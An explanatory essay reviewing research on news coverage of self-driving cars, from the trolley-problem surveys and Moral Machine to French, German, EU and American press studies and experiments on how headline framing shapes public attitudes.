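In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in Science in June 2016, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 1,928 Americans online about whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passengers to save more people. In one of the six surveys, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy a car that would protect them, and were about a third as likely to consider buying a self-driving car if the government required it to minimise deaths.

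The three researchers worried that such a law could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from buying safer cars. Carmakers risked outraging the public if their cars always protected passengers, and losing customers if the cars sacrificed them. Psychologists advised the companies to make people "feel both safe and virtuous", according to Quartz's *The guide psychologists gave carmakers*.

Rahwan's group at MIT also built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors two fatal outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred. The potential victims differed in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and some were crossing the road illegally. When the results appeared in Nature in October 2018, the site had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young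 over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries. People in another group, which included much of Latin America, favoured humans over pets less strongly than people elsewhere.

The experiment's 40 million answers are a poor guide to world opinion, because visitors chose to take part and many were young, educated men. Popular preferences also may not be a good basis for law. A German government ethics commission had already concluded in 2017 that a car must not choose between victims by age or sex, which rules out acting on one of the strongest preferences in the experiment.

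Engineers objected that the trolley problem had little to do with making cars safe. Andrew Chatham, who worked on Google's project, said in 2016 that its cars had never faced such a choice and that the answer was almost always to "slam on the brakes". *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* warns that the public could overlook other ethical questions if the trolley problem is the only one it associates with the cars. A car distributes risk all the time, for example when it gives a cyclist more room by moving closer to a lorry.

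The best-known crashes support this objection. An Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, in both cases because the software misread the scene. A better answer to the trolley problem would not have prevented either failure.

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan defended a version of the trolley problem in 2019 by comparing driving software to bull bars, the rigid metal bars on the front of some vehicles. The bars protect people inside but make collisions more dangerous for pedestrians. They shift some of the harm from one group to another without anyone choosing a victim, and driving software could do the same over thousands of crashes. This version is better for journalists because they can investigate it using injury figures for passengers, pedestrians and cyclists.

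Coverage of whom a self-driving car should save in a crash included at least one misleading story. In October 2016 Car and Driver quoted a Mercedes safety manager as saying that if a car could be sure of saving only one person, it should save the one inside. News outlets then ran headlines saying that Mercedes would sacrifice pedestrians. The company denied having such a policy and said neither programmers nor cars had the right to weigh human lives.

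### Company news and crash news, 2012 to 2018

French coverage grew about fiftyfold between 2012 and 2017, to almost 1,000 articles a year in six national newspapers. Lesteven and Thébert analysed those articles along with about 2,600 other press articles and 43,000 tweets published between December 2017 and early May 2018.

Almost nine in ten of the later articles named a company or, much less often, a public institution. Stories usually followed a company's latest announcement. Terms such as congestion, pollution and the sharing of public space were uncommon, so readers learned little about how the cars might affect cities. The carmaker Renault invested in the publisher of the magazine Challenges in December 2017, and the magazine then rose to second place in the number of articles on the subject, though this does not prove that Renault influenced them.

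Uber's fatal crash in March 2018 interrupted the company news. French newspapers relied heavily on the same news agency report, and many reused whole paragraphs from it. Interest had dropped by the third day but revived when police released a video and again when Arizona stopped Uber's tests. Few articles connected the crash with the death of a Tesla driver using Autopilot later that month. Most treated each crash as one company's problem, which was partly right because the two systems were very different.

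Twitter users had different priorities from newspapers. A technology trade show in Las Vegas that January drew 7,685 tweets and 26 articles, while the Uber crash drew 5,998 tweets and 106 articles. Fewer than 2% of all the tweets expressed an opinion, and many came from people who worked in technology or the media, so the tweets are poor evidence of what the French public thought.

A German study covered 359 articles published by five leading newspapers and news sites between May 2017 and October 2018. The study rated 74% of the articles as neutral in tone. At least one benefit was mentioned in 59% of articles, and at least one risk in 35%. Safety was the most common subject among both the benefits and the risks. Articles about traffic or technology were generally optimistic, while those about ethics or safety were more pessimistic.

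In the two weeks after a crash, articles and especially headlines became more negative, but the balance between optimistic and pessimistic arguments stayed about the same. The change in tone was modest, at 0.23 for headlines and 0.15 for whole articles on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Headlines that took a side also tended to be negative, even though the articles leaned positive. Schwarz and Faj (2025) note in *Public versus individual autonomous mobility and the reference to science* that people who read only headlines may therefore have got a worse impression of the cars than people who read the articles.

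Most of the articles (71%) did not explain how the systems worked, and 42% did not indicate how much of the driving the vehicle could do. The articles used 350 different terms for automated vehicles. A reader could easily have taken a Tesla crash as evidence about driverless cars.

### Cars and buses in Germany, 2018 to 2023

Schwarz and Faj extended the record of German coverage with 503 articles published between January 2018 and February 2023. They labelled each article's topic, the risks and benefits it mentioned, whom it held responsible, its tone and what it recommended. They then used a statistical method to group similar articles into three frames. They also separated articles about automated public transport, mostly small buses on trial in German towns, from articles about cars or the technology in general.

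| Frame | All articles | Cars and general | Public transport only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral stories about traffic and business | 37% | 34% | 42% |
| Concerns about safety and regulation | 29% | 41% | 8% |
| Benefits of science and technology | 34% | 25% | 50% |

News stories raising concerns about safety and regulation peaked in March 2018, after Uber's crash, and became less common in later years. Stories about benefits were steadier, with small peaks when bus trials began or ended.

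The contrast between cars and buses is large, but it does not show that journalists preferred public transport. Regional newspapers published 87.5% of the articles, and a bus trial is a pleasant local story about something readers can try. National newspapers used the safety frame in 54% of their articles, and regional newspapers used it in 25%. The most heavily reported death also involved a car. It would be fairer to compare how the same newspapers covered cars and buses after similar events.

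The labels for tone and main topic were also less reliable than the rest, scoring 0.61 and 0.48 on a measure similar to kappa, and Schwarz and Faj advise caution in using them. They found that science was the main topic of only 5% of articles, and that scientists made recommendations in only 4.4%, even though universities took part in many of the bus trials.

### European coverage in 2024 and 2025

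The most recent large study, *Autonomous Vehicles. A media coverage analysis* (Damjanovski, Caielli and Reitis-Münstermann, 2026), comes from the European Commission and the European Parliament. It used software to analyse 2,921 articles from 2024 and 2025, found by searching 581 popular news sites in all 27 EU countries.

| Tone | Share | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 47.3% | 1,383 |
| Positive | 38.2% | 1,116 |
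| Negative | 14.4% | 422 |

The published report prints 1,383 beside the positive share, but that number fits the neutral share. The 1,116 in the table is the total minus the other two groups.

The software rated tone using only English translations of the headlines. This could explain why positive headlines outnumbered negative ones here, while the earlier German study found the reverse. A headline about Tesla's shares rising may count as positive even if it contains no praise for driverless cars. *An acceptance divergence*, another study of EU coverage, found mostly negative sentiment in news articles but mostly positive sentiment in policy documents. The results differ too much for any of these percentages to be a precise measure of the European press's attitude toward the cars.

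The software also assigned frames from a list of 14. The most common was "capacity and resources" (20%), which covers what the technology can do and what it needs. Next were "security and defence" (13.2%), "health and safety" (6.1%) and "economic" (5.3%). Fairness accounted for only 0.3% and morality for 0.2%, so the question of whom a car should kill in an unavoidable crash had almost disappeared from the news, as had most discussion of who gains and who loses.

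Damjanovski and colleagues interpret the security frame as a sign of public worry about road safety and hacking. But their search terms included "unmanned vehicles", which could also return stories about military machines, and left out "robotaxi". These choices may partly explain why the security frame ranked second.

Tesla was the company or person named most often in European press coverage, appearing in 10.1% of articles, followed by Musk with 6.0%. Of the ten largest groups of similar stories, the five about Tesla contained about 375 articles and the two about Waymo about 140. The busiest day was October 11, 2024, after Musk unveiled the Cybercab, with 53 articles, more than ten times the daily average. The press was still paying more attention to the Cybercab than to Waymo's robotaxis, although Tesla had no robotaxi service at the time and Waymo was already giving at least 100,000 paid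 rides a week.

Coverage increased in 2025, and both positive and negative headlines became more common relative to neutral ones. Most of the favourable stories were about robotaxi launches and partnerships, while many of the unfavourable ones were about investigations of Autopilot and attacks on Waymo's cars in Los Angeles. Germany's trials of automated public transport received much less attention than Tesla.

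### American coverage

Schwarz and Faj summarise a study, led by Penmetsa, of more than 1.7 million American news articles published between 2016 and 2022. Coverage was heaviest in 2018, with sharp rises in negative tone that the researchers attributed to crashes. In a separate study of Twitter, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues found that the share of tweets about Uber that were negative rose from 19% to 30% after its car killed Herzberg, while the positive share fell from 27% to 23%.

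There does not seem to be a comparable study of American coverage from 2023 to 2026, a period that includes the collapse of Cruise, Waymo's expansion and California's freeway ban. General claims about how the American press now treats driverless cars therefore rest on impressions.

Research on news coverage of AI in general gives a partial idea of how the media have framed self-driving cars. *Disappointment or hype*, a study of three leading American newspapers, found a cautious tone and more interest in current uses than in distant possibilities. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were those who made or sold it. If the same is true of robotaxis, a story that quotes only Waymo will tend to be more positive than one that also quotes a firefighter or a taxi driver.

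Individual stories can frame the same company very differently. *Waymo recalls 3800 vehicles over safety concerns*, from AllSides, a site that compares news outlets by political leaning, describes a 2026 recall after cars drove into floodwater. It also summarises an article from the newsletter Slow Boring that called Waymo "a feminist issue", arguing that robotaxis help women who drive children and elderly parents around or fear harassment late at night.

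### Do frames change people's minds?

Experiments suggest that wording can change people's reactions, at least briefly. In an experiment published in 2018, people who saw positive headlines about driverless cars were more willing to ride in one than people who saw negative headlines. In 2019, Tara Goddard and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave people different versions of a news story about a driver hitting a pedestrian. Readers blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more when the text focused on the driver's actions. Choices in reporting Herzberg's death, such as whether to begin with her crossing the road or with Uber's software, could have affected blame in the same way.

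Penn State's *Proper messaging is vital for autonomous vehicles as the technology emerges* reported that people's emotional responses to promotional messages significantly affected their views of self-driving cars. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, by Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, examined Cruise's posts on X after its 2023 crash. It found more positive replies when the company's message suited the stage of the crisis and how much the public blamed the company, though Cruise still lost its permits. The study had no comparison group, and people who reply to a company's posts are an unusual audience.

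Surveys have found different links between news habits and attitudes to self-driving cars. In one cited by Schwarz and Faj, people who paid more attention to news about the cars were more anxious and less excited about them. In another, Chinese students who used more mass media were more willing to use the cars. Anxious people may look for more news, and Chinese coverage may be more favourable, so neither survey shows that the news caused the attitude.

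The headline experiment is better evidence of cause, because the researchers decided what each person read, but it measured an immediate reaction to a single message. In ordinary life, people see competing stories over months, hear from friends, or watch the cars on their own streets. German coverage was mostly neutral or favourable, yet about half of Germans said they would not consider using a driverless vehicle, according to surveys that Schwarz and Faj cite. Americans' fear of the cars rose by ten points around the time of the 2018 crashes, but nobody can separate the effect of the crashes from that of how journalists described them.

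### Complaints of bias from both sides

Supporters of self-driving cars think the press exaggerates the cars' failures. In October 2016 Musk told reporters that if a negative article put people off using autonomous vehicles, "you're killing people". In 2018 he complained that a Tesla crash that broke someone's ankle was front-page news while about 40,000 annual road deaths got almost no coverage. He was mostly defending Autopilot, but Waymo's supporters now make the same complaint about robotaxis. Wong also suggests, in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers*, that fatal crashes involving self-driving cars may have had more attention than their frequency warrants.

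Critics think the press has been too willing to repeat companies' claims. In 2020 the researcher Liza Dixon popularised the term "autonowashing" for making a vehicle sound more automated than it is. Journalists contribute to this when they call Tesla's driver assistance "self-driving", or when they report a launch date without mentioning that the company has missed earlier ones.

Both complaints have some support, because they concern different kinds of story. French newspapers published more than 100 articles about the death of one woman in Arizona, at a time when about nine people a day were dying on French roads. They built most of their other coverage around company announcements. Tone does not show whether an article is reliable, since a calm article can mislead readers by repeating a company's forecast, and an alarming one about a car that drove into a flood can be accurate.

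Researchers could test the supporters' complaint by counting the articles about similarly severe crashes in one city, some involving robotaxis and others only human drivers. The robotaxi crashes would almost certainly get more articles, so it would be more useful to check how many articles mention the crash rates of both the robotaxi fleet and human drivers. Without both rates, a reader can't tell whether the crash was typical.
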